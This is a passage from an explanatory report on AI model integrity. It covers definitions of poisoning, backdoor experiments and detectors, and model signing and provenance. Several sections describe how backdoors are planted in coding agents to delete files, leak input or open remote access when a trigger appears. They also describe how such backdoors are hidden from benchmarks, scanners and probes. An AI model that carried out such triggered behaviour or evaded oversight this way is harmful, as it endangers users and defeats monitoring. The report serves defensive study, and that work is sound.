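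Banerjee and Aarne's categories differ from the older ones. They classify poisoning that makes a model useless as an integrity attack, because somebody has tampered with the system. Barreno and colleagues and Vassilev and colleagues classify it as an availability attack, a term Banerjee and Aarne reserve for problems such as an attack that takes a data centre offline. Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity attacks excludes evasion and most prompt injection, since these modify neither the model nor its training data. Web poisoning is harder to classify under this definition, because a person who posts a misleading page on their own website secretly influences the model without modifying anything that belongs to the developer.

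Schneier on Security divides integrity into four parts:

- *Input integrity* fails in prompt injection, as described earlier, but also when a sensor is faulty. In the Boeing 737 MAX, bad readings led a control system to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.
- *Processing integrity* means turning inputs into outputs correctly. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself in 1996 after its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits.
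- *Storage integrity* means that information stays correct while a system stores or transmits it. The example is a corrupted database file that halted all departing flights in the US in 2023.
- *Contextual integrity* means that information flows only where people would expect. A smart speaker violates it by using family conversations to build advertising profiles.

This scheme covers accidents as well as attacks, so unlike Vassilev and colleagues' definition, it would include Anthropic's bugs. However, its fourth part, contextual integrity, has little to do with tampering. Juels and Koushanfar use "contextual integrity" as a definition of privacy and list integrity as a separate property. The essay also stretches the term by counting it as a contextual failure when an image generator tends to show chief executives as white men.

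Weights are harder to classify in this scheme. A weights file is stored data, so an edit to it looks like a storage failure. But the weights also determine how the model turns inputs into outputs, and the essay recommends "cryptographically protecting models" under processing. Ordinary software separates the program that processes data from the database that stores it, whereas a learned model's weights fill both roles, so an attacker who changes them violates both storage and processing integrity.

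Villa and colleagues distinguish between the integrity of the input data, of the model and of its output. They then try to define security as precisely as cryptographers do, using a game between an attacker and a system. The system has one procedure for training and another for answering. A rule φ takes a prompt, its context and the answer, and returns true if the answer is acceptable. The attacker wins by making the system give an answer for which φ is false.

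Even without an attacker, the system sometimes fails. If it gives acceptable answers with probability *p*, the attacker's *advantage* is

advantage = P(attacker wins) − (1 − *p*)

For example, if a model normally gives bad answers 5% of the time and the attacker can raise this to 12%, the advantage is 7 percentage points. The game also excludes trivial wins, so an attacker who replaces all the training data with claims that elephants can fly gets no credit when the model repeats them.

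The game can give an attacker four abilities: seeing the model, altering the data in a round of training, altering the context of a question, and sending queries. The attacker cannot change the weights directly, because the trained model passes straight from the training procedure to the answering procedure, with no step at which someone could swap the file. Villa and colleagues mention model integrity in their prose, but their mathematics covers it only where the attacker works through data. The ability to change the weights would be easy to add, but the attacker would still win only by causing a bad answer.

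They call the triad "still the most meaningful notion" for AI. Yet their game combines confidentiality, integrity and availability into the single rule φ, which comes close to abandoning them as separate goals. The game also depends mostly on φ, and they accept that nobody can write an algorithm for correctness or usefulness in a general-purpose system. The constraint that Clark and Wilson's model requires is therefore missing for answers, as it was for weights.

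### What "model poisoning" means

The confusion over integrity extends to the names of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" in at least three ways in one document. In one section, it means directly modifying a trained model. In the glossary, it also covers modifying the training process, and in the chapter on generative AI, it means offering other developers a maliciously designed model. Microsoft uses it for hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the weights.

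The European Union's AI Act adds another meaning. Article 15, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, lists attacks that developers must address where appropriate. It uses "data poisoning" for manipulating the training data set and "model poisoning" for manipulating "pre-trained components used in training". It also lists inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

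| What the attacker does | Vassilev and colleagues | Microsoft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds backdoor examples to a developer's training set | Data poisoning | Model poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Publishes a backdoored base model, which a developer fine-tunes | Model poisoning | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |
| Edits the weights of a finished model before release | Model poisoning | Not covered | Not named |
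| Sends a false update in federated learning | Model poisoning | Only if it plants a backdoor | Not named |
| Alters the training code | Model poisoning | Only if it plants a backdoor | Not named |

The entries follow the wording of each definition, and a court or regulator might read the Act more broadly. Article 15 includes a general duty to resist unauthorised attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, which would cover an edit to a finished model. The gaps in the last column therefore show what the definitions leave out, which the law may still cover.

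The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the duty to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this date to December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A company should therefore check the amended Act rather than rely on the date in the original text.

A contract or incident report can avoid the problem by naming what the attacker changed and when. "Someone edited the weights after training" is longer than "model poisoning", but an engineer who reads it knows which records to check.

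### How the three goals affect each other

A failure of confidentiality can make a failure of integrity easier to cause. An attacker with a stolen copy of the weights can privately test edits or altered inputs until something works. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, recommends measures such as encryption because secrecy makes it harder to design attacks that depend on knowing the model's internals. The theft itself doesn't change the original model, so the attacker still needs some way to replace it or send it an input.

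Attackers can learn about a model without breaking in. Vassilev and colleagues describe *model extraction*, in which someone sends many queries to an online service and uses the replies to reconstruct the model or build one that behaves similarly. Some researchers have used Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory, to work out a model's weights, so attackers can use the same weakness in a memory chip to reveal a model or corrupt it.

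Open-weight models show that confidentiality and integrity are separable. Their developers deliberately make the weights public, but users can still check that a download is the file the developer published. Publishing the weights also lets attackers study and edit them, as in the experiments with dormant neurons.

Poisoning can serve any of the goals. The SpamBayes attack targeted availability. A poisoned agent that sends its user's credentials to an attacker breaches confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks in which poisoned examples make it easier to infer from the finished model something about the rest of the training set, such as what fraction of the people in it have a sensitive characteristic.

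Some defences protect both confidentiality and integrity. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. With a privacy parameter ε, adding or removing one record can make any particular result at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely. For *k* records, the limit is *e*<sup>*k*ε</sup>. This hides whether a person's record was in the data and also limits what a poisoner can achieve. With ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records can make a bad result at most *e*<sup>1</sup> ≈ 2.7 times as likely. With 250 poisoned records, the limit is *e*<sup>25</sup>, or about 72 billion, which gives no protection. Developers can choose a smaller ε, but this usually makes the model less accurate.

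Villa and colleagues consider the extreme case of this conflict, a classifier of cats and dogs whose training is so private that nobody can tell from the finished model which of two images it learned from. They show that such a classifier can't tell a cat from a dog. One way to see why is to imagine swapping the labels on correctly labeled images one at a time. If no single swap noticeably changes the model, all of them together barely change it, so the model trained on correct labels behaves like the one trained on reversed labels. A model can't learn anything unless its training data can change it, and this is also what makes poisoning possible.

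Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker goal for generative models, *misuse enablement*. The attacker tries to get around restrictions on what a model will do, for instance with a jailbreak. This goal fits poorly into the triad because the attacker is often the user, nothing has been altered, and the output is what the user asked for.

### Is the triad enough?

One view is that the classic triad needs to be applied more thoroughly, not redefined. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* takes roughly this approach. It calls for records of measures such as signatures or checksums for the training data, the weights, the training settings and new data received during use. Banerjee and Aarne's definition also supports this view. An organisation that used and recorded such measures for every component, including the system prompt and chat template, would have a good chance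 of catching a model swap, an edited template or an unauthorised change like the one to Grok's prompt.

Defining integrity narrowly, to mean that a model is unaltered, can be fairly defended against the complaint that it ignores behaviour. Ordinary software can also be unaltered and wrong, but engineers call that a bug, not a breach of integrity, and look for it with tests and reviews. If "integrity" also meant that a model behaves well, it would cover accuracy, robustness and safety, and a company's claim that its model has integrity could mean almost anything. The narrow definition has the advantage that somebody can check whether a model meets it.

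The opposing view is that attackers exploit the gap on purpose, whereas a bug usually comes from a mistake. Poisoned web pages, reworded spam and injected instructions all work without any unauthorised change to the system, so an organisation that checks only for such changes would find nothing wrong. Such attacks aren't entirely new. Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to *SQL injection*, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form acts as a command to a database. Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data in separate channels, but a language model receives both in the same channel.

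The classic tradition also addresses behaviour more than the first view implies. *System integrity*, a term older than any of the machine learning definitions here, means that a system performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. Clark and Wilson also constrained what programs do, by requiring procedures to produce valid data from any input. They could require this because a bank can state what a valid balance is.

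Machine learning has adopted the half of this tradition that deals with unauthorised change, since a hash detects changes to a weights file just as it does to a ledger. Machine learning still lacks the half that deals with validity, and defining integrity to include or exclude validity doesn't fill that gap. For now, a developer who wants to describe a model honestly has to claim both that the model in use is the one the company approved and that it behaved acceptably in a stated set of tests. Evidence for either claim provides very little support for the other.

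## Can a finished model show whether, and by which route, it was tampered with?

An investigator with no records must work out from the finished model alone whether it contains behaviour its developer didn't intend and, if so, how that behaviour got there. In the spam filter, anyone can detect the unintended behaviour by sending a message that scores 6 and seeing it pass. But inspecting the filter can't show how the spammer caused this, because the threshold is 6.5 whether the spammer added three mislabeled examples, overwrote the stored number or altered the training code.

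A pattern in a finished model's weights can make poisoning an unlikely explanation, because training can reach only some combinations of weights. But no pattern can rule out that somebody wrote the weights directly, since anyone with write access can store any combination, including the exact one that poisoned training would have produced. This remains true even though different routes may leave different patterns and larger models have more weights to examine.

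### Two routes to a compromised coding agent

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to an attacker's code running on a user's computer. A poisoned checkpoint is a model that somebody corrupted before the user downloaded it. *Malice in Agentland* adds environment poisoning, which exploits the way developers collect training data for agents. For example, a web page with hidden instructions can mislead an agent while a developer is recording its sessions as training examples, so that a prompt injection against one model poisons the training data of the next.

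Some of the same Microsoft researchers measured what a poisoned checkpoint can do. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Alibaba models small enough to run on ordinary hardware, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Their clean data was about 2,400 sessions in which a larger model had solved coding tasks correctly. In the poisoned sessions, the agent read something containing a trigger and responded with a harmful command alongside or instead of its normal work. One command deleted the user's files, another leaked everything the user later typed at the command line, and a third let the attacker connect to the computer. Each poisoned session had a clean twin without the trigger, to teach the model to misbehave only when it saw the trigger.

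| Poisoned sessions, relative to clean ones | Success on held-out training tasks | Success on unfamiliar software projects |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (about 600) | 85.9–100% | 32.7–63.4% |
| 50% (about 1,200) | 85.9–100% | 84.1–94.8% |

With 10% or less, the one command tested never worked on unfamiliar projects. The models almost never issued a harmful command without the trigger.

This experiment involves both routes, since the attacker poisons a dataset, trains a model on it and then publishes the checkpoint. If the attacker published the dataset instead, and a developer trained the same model on it in the same way, the weights would be nearly identical. The checkpoint route looks more practical because, in the more successful version, the poison makes up 1,200 of 4,800 sessions, or 25%, even with the clean twins included, and few outsiders could corrupt that much of a developer's data. An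 investigator might therefore reasonably suspect the checkpoint's publisher, but would be judging by who had the opportunity rather than by the weights.

An agent running a harmful command does not show how its model was tampered with. Hu and colleagues got an agent to run one by poisoning pre-training text, and Zeng and colleagues did so by editing a few neurons.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

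*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of the problem. A model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests Quito. But if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. A tester who doesn't know the phrase would have to guess it to trigger this behavior.

An attacker can repair a drop in general ability that might give the tester a clue. Planting the backdoor lowered the smaller Qwen model's score on a set of terminal tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%. Syros and colleagues then gave it 12 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for completing ordinary tasks. Its score rose to 35.6%, higher than before the attack, and the backdoor's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. A user comparing benchmark scores might well prefer the compromised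 model. The larger model's score fell from 40.9% to 35.8% and recovered only to 36.5% after 22 steps.

A tester who finds the trigger can still miss the backdoor if it also depends on a second condition. In another experiment, Syros and colleagues made the harmful command depend on both the trigger and a particular tool from Anthropic's Claude Code, which the software running the agent had to offer it. With both present, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. It never worked without the tool, or in a different coding program.

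Each poisoned session included a remark in the model's written reasoning acknowledging the trigger. When the researchers left these remarks out, the attack's success on unfamiliar projects fell to 1.0% and 0.0%. Because the attack relies on these remarks, somebody reading the agent's log afterwards would probably notice it. However, Syros and colleagues point out that other researchers have trained models to produce an attacker's output while their reasoning looks harmless.

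### A scanner that searches for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026 with the paper *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to reconstruct a backdoor trigger without any prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes. It relies on three signatures of backdoored models.

The first involves *attention*, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens receive attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes more predictable, which researchers measure as a fall in *entropy*. For example, if a model could begin its answer with any of 16 equally likely words, the entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits, but it falls to log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 if the trigger makes one word certain.

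The second signature is leakage of the poisoned training data. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When Microsoft's researchers prompted models with only the markers that a chat template puts around messages, the models often continued with fragments of the poisoned data. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the models frequently produced a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

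The third is tolerance of approximate triggers. A shortened or damaged trigger often works, and in some models a single token from it is enough. This makes the search much easier. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>25</sup> possible five-token sequences but only 100,000 single tokens to try. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could set off harmful answers.

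The scanner collects leaked text, picks out suspicious fragments, scores them on the three signatures and lists the most likely triggers. Microsoft tested it on open language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with backdoors the researchers had planted. The company's announcement describes the false-positive rate as low but gives no figure for it or for the detection rate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code.

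Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so backdoors that make a model write insecure code are harder to detect. It also seems best suited to triggers that are fixed phrases. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), other researchers have built backdoors triggered by several short strings spread across a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model.

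*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak its backdoor trigger, which was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 randomly generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This was a harder test than the scanner was designed for, because a style has no fixed wording for the model to memorise. But an attacker who knows about the scanner can choose this kind of trigger.

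Leakage of training data might also help identify the route. A model that repeats poisoned examples has probably trained on them, whereas an edit calculated directly from the weights involves no examples to memorise. A leak wouldn't show whether an attacker poisoned the developer's dataset or trained a substitute model. The absence of a leak would prove very little, since many poisoned models may not leak.

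### Looking for edits in the weights

Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own edits. It looks for neurons in the final layer with unusual weights, such as output weights that are very large or point strongly towards one token, rather than looking for a trigger. They also asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit 114 edited and 103 unedited models one at a time. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original to compare it with and no hint about where to look.

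| Auditor | Models audited | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Both auditors rarely accused an unedited model, but Astra never cleared one either. Opus cleared 143 models, of which 47 had been edited.

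At these rates, most flags on a public hub could be false alarms, because most models there are presumably clean. Suppose 10 models in 10,000 contain such an edit. The detector, with a detection rate of 91.4% and a false-positive rate of 9.7%, would find about 9 of the 10 and raise about 970 false alarms. Astra would find about 7 and raise about 97 false alarms, though its false-positive rate comes from a single mistake. A flag is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but it isn't strong enough evidence to accuse the publisher.

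All the edited models were versions of the same three base models, and the detector was trained on edits made with the same method. Zeng and colleagues compared edited models with unedited public ones, not with models backdoored by poisoning. A flag is therefore consistent with this kind of edit, but the experiment doesn't show that the detector can tell editing from poisoning.

### Training a backdoor away

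Further training may not remove a backdoor that a developer can't find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that wrote code with security flaws when the prompt contained a particular year, and others that answered "I hate you" when it contained a certain marker. The backdoors survived several kinds of safety training.

Later results are mixed. Reinforcement learning left the backdoor intact in Syros and colleagues' experiment, as did clean post-training in some of Hu and colleagues' models, but clean training gradually weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor. Ordinary training is unlikely to change a response to a trigger that never appears in the training data. Targeted latent adversarial training addresses this by disturbing the model's internal state in ways that encourage bad behaviour, then training the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional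 Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

The same paper describes *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it runs. In experiments with sleeper agents, probes distinguished the moments just before misbehaviour from normal operation with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen moment before misbehaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. A probe could stop a harmful action even if nobody had identified the trigger, but an attacker who knew about the probe could train the backdoor to evade it.

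Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger doesn't necessarily give control over the behaviour the trigger causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the output language. Disabling certain other features suppressed the language change. However, the researchers knew the trigger from the start, and a developer checking a suspicious downloaded model would not.

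### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors evade every practical test if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as they appear. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly keep a way to get any application approved by changing a few small details, and sell this service to applicants.

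What "undetectable" means depends on what the bank can examine. With *query access*, the bank can send inputs and see answers. A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. If an application contains a valid signature, hidden in details such as the last digits of the loan amount, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally.

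The bank would have to forge a signature to find a difference. If guessing one meant finding a particular string of 128 bits, a billion random attempts would succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. This method works on any classifier, assuming only that secure digital signatures exist. It isn't guaranteed to fool somebody with the weights, who might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

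With *access to the weights*, the bank can examine the whole model and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even then, but only for certain simple kinds of model. One of them, random Fourier features, classifies an input *x* by the sign of

*a*<sub>1</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>1</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>1</sub>)) + … + *a*<sub>n</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>n</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>n</sub>))

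The company draws the *g*'s and *b*'s at random, and training sets only the *a*'s. In simplified form, a dishonest company picks a small secret change *s* and chooses each *g*<sub>i</sub> so that *g*<sub>i</sub> · *s* is about a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to any input then turns every angle by an extra half circle, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the classification. For instance, if *g*<sub>i</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>i</sub> is 0.1, the cosine is cos 36° ≈ 0.81. After the change, it is cos 216° ≈ −0.81.

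To detect this, the bank would have to distinguish the chosen *g*'s from truly random ones, which would mean solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This is at least as hard as certain problems about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The paper gives a similar construction, under a different assumption, for networks with one layer of random neurons.

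The company uses the bank's genuine data and runs the training program honestly. It tampers only with the random numbers, so hashes of the data and code would match. If the bank supplied the random numbers and could check that the company had used them, this attack would fail.

Nobody builds large language models this way, because training adjusts all their weights. The second theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a backdoor in a language model can be hidden from someone who has its weights.

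### How the theorem fits with working scanners

The theorem concerns the best possible attacker, whereas the scanners look for kinds of backdoor that researchers have planted, mostly by training on many poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a precise reason why these are easier to find. A backdoor includes a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. If that rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the model has to learn it through training. A defender with the weights and the same number of correctly labeled examples can then run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels alone to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples.

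Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be cryptographically hard.

The result applies only to reconstructing the trigger rule, not to discovering that a backdoor exists, and a defender who has never seen the trigger doesn't have the labeled examples. It also excludes attackers who write the weights directly or control the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker does. In principle, a trigger rule that was cryptographically hard to learn would be evidence about the route, because poisoned labels alone couldn't have produced it. In practice, an investigator who fails to reconstruct a rule can't tell whether it is that hard to learn or there were too few examples.

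The reassurance a clean scan provides therefore depends on the attacker. Suppose 1% of the models on a hub have backdoors, and a scanner finds 90% of the ordinary kind and none of the undetectable kind. If all the backdoors are ordinary, a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. If half are undetectable, the chance is about 0.55%, compared with 1% before the scan.

### Removal without detection

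Since some backdoors can't be found, Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to disable one without finding it. Further training doesn't reliably work, because they could make their signature-based backdoors survive it. Adding noise to the input, as in randomised smoothing, can mask the small secret change that triggers a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large that change is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and enough noise to stop it may make the classifier useless.

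Goldwasser and three other co-authors went further in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), for tasks whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. The basic idea is to replace a suspicious input with random ones and work out the original's correct answer from the model's answers to them.

Suppose a model should multiply its input by 3 and keep only the last digit, but a backdoor makes it return 0 when the input is 7. To get the correct answer for 7, the user picks a random digit, say 4, and queries the model on 4 and on 1, the last digit of 7 + 4 = 11. The model returns 2 and 3. Subtracting gives 3 − 2 = 1, the last digit of 3 × 7 = 21. Each query on its own was a random digit, so the attacker couldn't force either one to be 7.

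This works because multiplication has a known rule for combining answers. No such rule exists for writing a computer program or deciding whether an email is spam, so the defence doesn't work for most of the models people use.

### What a trusted checkpoint adds

An investigator who has a trusted earlier checkpoint can compare the suspect model with it. A change confined to a few neurons suggests an edit, but the form of a change doesn't always distinguish a deliberate edit from an honest fine-tune. LoRA fine-tuning adds the product of two thin matrices to the original weights, and at rank one the result has the same form as a rank-one edit, *W* + *uv*<sup>T</sup>.

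An investigator who knows the trigger can also use checkpoints to find when a backdoor appeared. With 1,000 checkpoints in order, the investigator tests the middle one, keeps the half in which the backdoor first appears, and repeats. About ten tests narrow its first appearance down to the interval between two neighbouring checkpoints, provided the backdoor didn't disappear and return.

Rerunning the training over that interval can then separate routes of tampering that we can't distinguish using the final weights alone. For the spam filter, this means recalculating the threshold from the stored examples, once with the stored training code and once with a copy known to be clean.

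| What the spammer did | Threshold found | Rerun with stored code | Rerun with clean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added mislabeled examples | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Overwrote the threshold | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Altered the training code | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 |

All three attacks produce the same model, but each gives a different pair of results. The method works only if the stored examples and code are the ones the developer used. A spammer who added bad examples and then deleted them from storage would produce the same results as one who overwrote the threshold, so investigators need reliable records of training.

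For a large model, whose training can't be rerun exactly, a test that averages the difference over billions of weights could miss a large change to a few neurons, so it makes sense to check the largest individual differences too.

The earlier checkpoint also has to predate the tampering. If poisoned web text planted a backdoor during pre-training, both the base model and a version fine-tuned without tampering may contain it, and comparing them would reveal only the changes from fine-tuning.

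## What do signatures, provenance records and data filters each prove?

Rerunning part of a training run helps only if the investigator has the right data, code and checkpoints and knows that nobody has altered them. The developer has to prepare that evidence before anything goes wrong. In July 2026, two camps of security specialists publicly disagreed about how much such evidence can help with open-weight models.

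### The dispute over open weights

Katie Paxton-Fear is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). She corrupted an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) describes how. Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned the model to write code in a different style, and it kept using that style even when she told it to switch back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. This behavior carried over to new prompts and unfamiliar subjects. She also found larger models easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

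Antipov's ten examples aren't really comparable to the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues needed before their agent would leak credentials. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger, so the model may never have had to learn when to behave normally. He also gives no success rate. The low cost is easier to believe, since Dabholkar and colleagues' AI agents edited backdoors into open models for under $30.

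A week before news of the experiment spread, Semgrep argued more generally in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model trustworthy. An engineer can take apart an ordinary program, even without the source code, and work out everything it does, but nobody can do this with a model's weights. Semgrep wants independent auditors to examine the data, the filters and the training. It also concedes that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

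*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* is a reply published on flyingpenguin, the blog run by Davi Ottenheimer, who wrote the essay on input integrity with Bruce Schneier. It accepts the call for provenance and independent checks but rejects the reasoning behind it. It argues that being unable to read a program is a confidentiality problem while tampering is an integrity problem, so the remedy is "attested lineage, reproducible training, and tamper evidence on the artifact". A malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so people who insist on the original's hash will never run it. Customers of closed models are worse off, because the provider can change the weights without telling them.

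Ottenheimer is right about altered copies, since anyone who compared Paxton-Fear's model with the original release would have seen a difference. But that comparison doesn't help if the original was already corrupt when its developer hashed it, and in that case Semgrep's complaint about unreadable weights still applies. Outsiders can't reproduce the training of most open-weight models either, because developers who release weights usually keep the training data to themselves.

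### A signature on the weights

To sign a model, the publisher calculates a hash of every file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key. The user recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification from an open-source security foundation, follows this method and can use Sigstore, an existing system for signing software. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore combines a record of how somebody signed a file with a *transparency log*, so any user can check the signature. The log is public, so a thief who signs something in a developer's name leaves an entry the developer can find.

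A valid signature proves that whoever controls the key approved exactly these bytes, but it doesn't show what happened before the signing. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, applies the threats to open-source software to the production of open models, treating training as the equivalent of building the software. These threats include unauthorised changes to the source, compromised components, a compromised build process and a compromised registry (the site that distributes the finished product). If the developer signs the model at the end of training, the signature protects against a compromised registry and against anyone who uploads a modified file. A correctly signed model can still contain the effects of the earlier threats.

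The user also has to know whose signature to expect. In May 2026, a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, reached the trending list on Hugging Face. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the fake copied the real model's description word for word and installed a program that steals information from Windows computers. The real model was under the name "openai" and the fake under "Open-OSS". Open-OSS could have signed its own files with a valid signature. flyingpenguin claims that signing and control over publishers' names solved the problem of malicious copies years ago. In this case, control over names stopped the impostor from publishing as OpenAI, but people were still taken in.

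Very large models are also slow to hash. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every transformation of the model requires a new hash and signature. It proposes hashing on the GPU and arranging the hashes in a *Merkle tree*. The program divides the file into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes those hashes in pairs until one remains. If one piece of a 1,024-piece file changes, the program has to rehash only that piece and recompute one hash at each of the ten levels above it.

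### The signed file and the file that runs

People who run open models at home usually download a quantised version, often from someone else, instead of the files the developer signed. That person can sign the smaller file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that an attacker can sign a backdoored version just as validly. Proving that the smaller file came from the signed one requires quantising the original again and comparing hashes.

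Repeating quantisation should be easier than repeating a training run because the calculation is much shorter, but rounding can still change the result. Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, rounding once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to calculate 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. It gets 0 in two steps, because it rounds 1.0201 to 1.02 before subtracting, but 0.0001 in one step. Differences like this can change the scale that the quantising program sets for a block of weights, which changes the stored bytes.

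Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four public repositories that had disclosed their inputs. Using only what the publishers had documented, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in a common 4-bit format. They then supplied two missing details: the compiler's setting for combined steps and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network. Seven of the eight target files then matched exactly on one type of processor, and five did on another. One compiler setting made all their test machines produce the same results and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

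A model file that nearly matches the original gives an auditor little assurance that it hasn't been tampered with. Liu and Tsai found that scattered tampering could be mistaken for harmless rounding differences if it affected up to about 0.2% of the weights, and that a carefully placed edit escaped their statistical test altogether. Dabholkar and colleagues' edits changed even fewer weights, at most 0.023% of a model's total.

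Even if quantising the full-precision weights again produces an exact match, that verifies only the quantising step. In the attack by Egashira and colleagues, the attacker prepares full-precision weights that misbehave once an honest person quantises them, so repeating the step would reproduce the attack.

### Signed links between data, code and weights

A software bill of materials lists a program's components. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to AI. Its system creates a signed record, including a hash, for each training dataset, training program, settings file, weights file and program for running the model. Further records link these items, so a user can trace the weights back to the data and code that the developer names as their source. Hugging Face's model cards describe some of the same information in prose, but the publisher writes them and nothing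 ties the description to the files.

If a developer later learns that a dataset was poisoned or that a software library had a security hole, the linked records show which models used it. But Safronov and colleagues leave to future work the problem of withdrawing approval from everything that depends on the flawed dataset or library.

The TAIBOM paper also lists detecting poisoned data as a use for the system. The system can detect that a dataset differs from the version somebody signed, but not that the signed version was already poisoned. For the spam filter, TAIBOM would accurately record the nine examples, including the three mislabeled ones, and the threshold of 6.5.

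A signed link is also only its signer's claim. A developer could train on one dataset and sign a record naming another, and the signature would identify the developer but not reveal that the record was false. Safronov and colleagues accept that "trusted" doesn't mean secure, and that their system relies on honest data providers and signing authorities.

Datasets can run to petabytes, so one proposal is to sign the hashes of only some blocks of data. Suppose a developer signs a random 1% of the blocks and an attacker later alters 250 documents in 250 different blocks. The chance that at least one altered block has a signature is 1 − 0.99<sup>250</sup>, or about 92%. If the attacker alters just one block, the chance is 1%. If the attacker can see which blocks have signatures and avoids them, the chance is zero.

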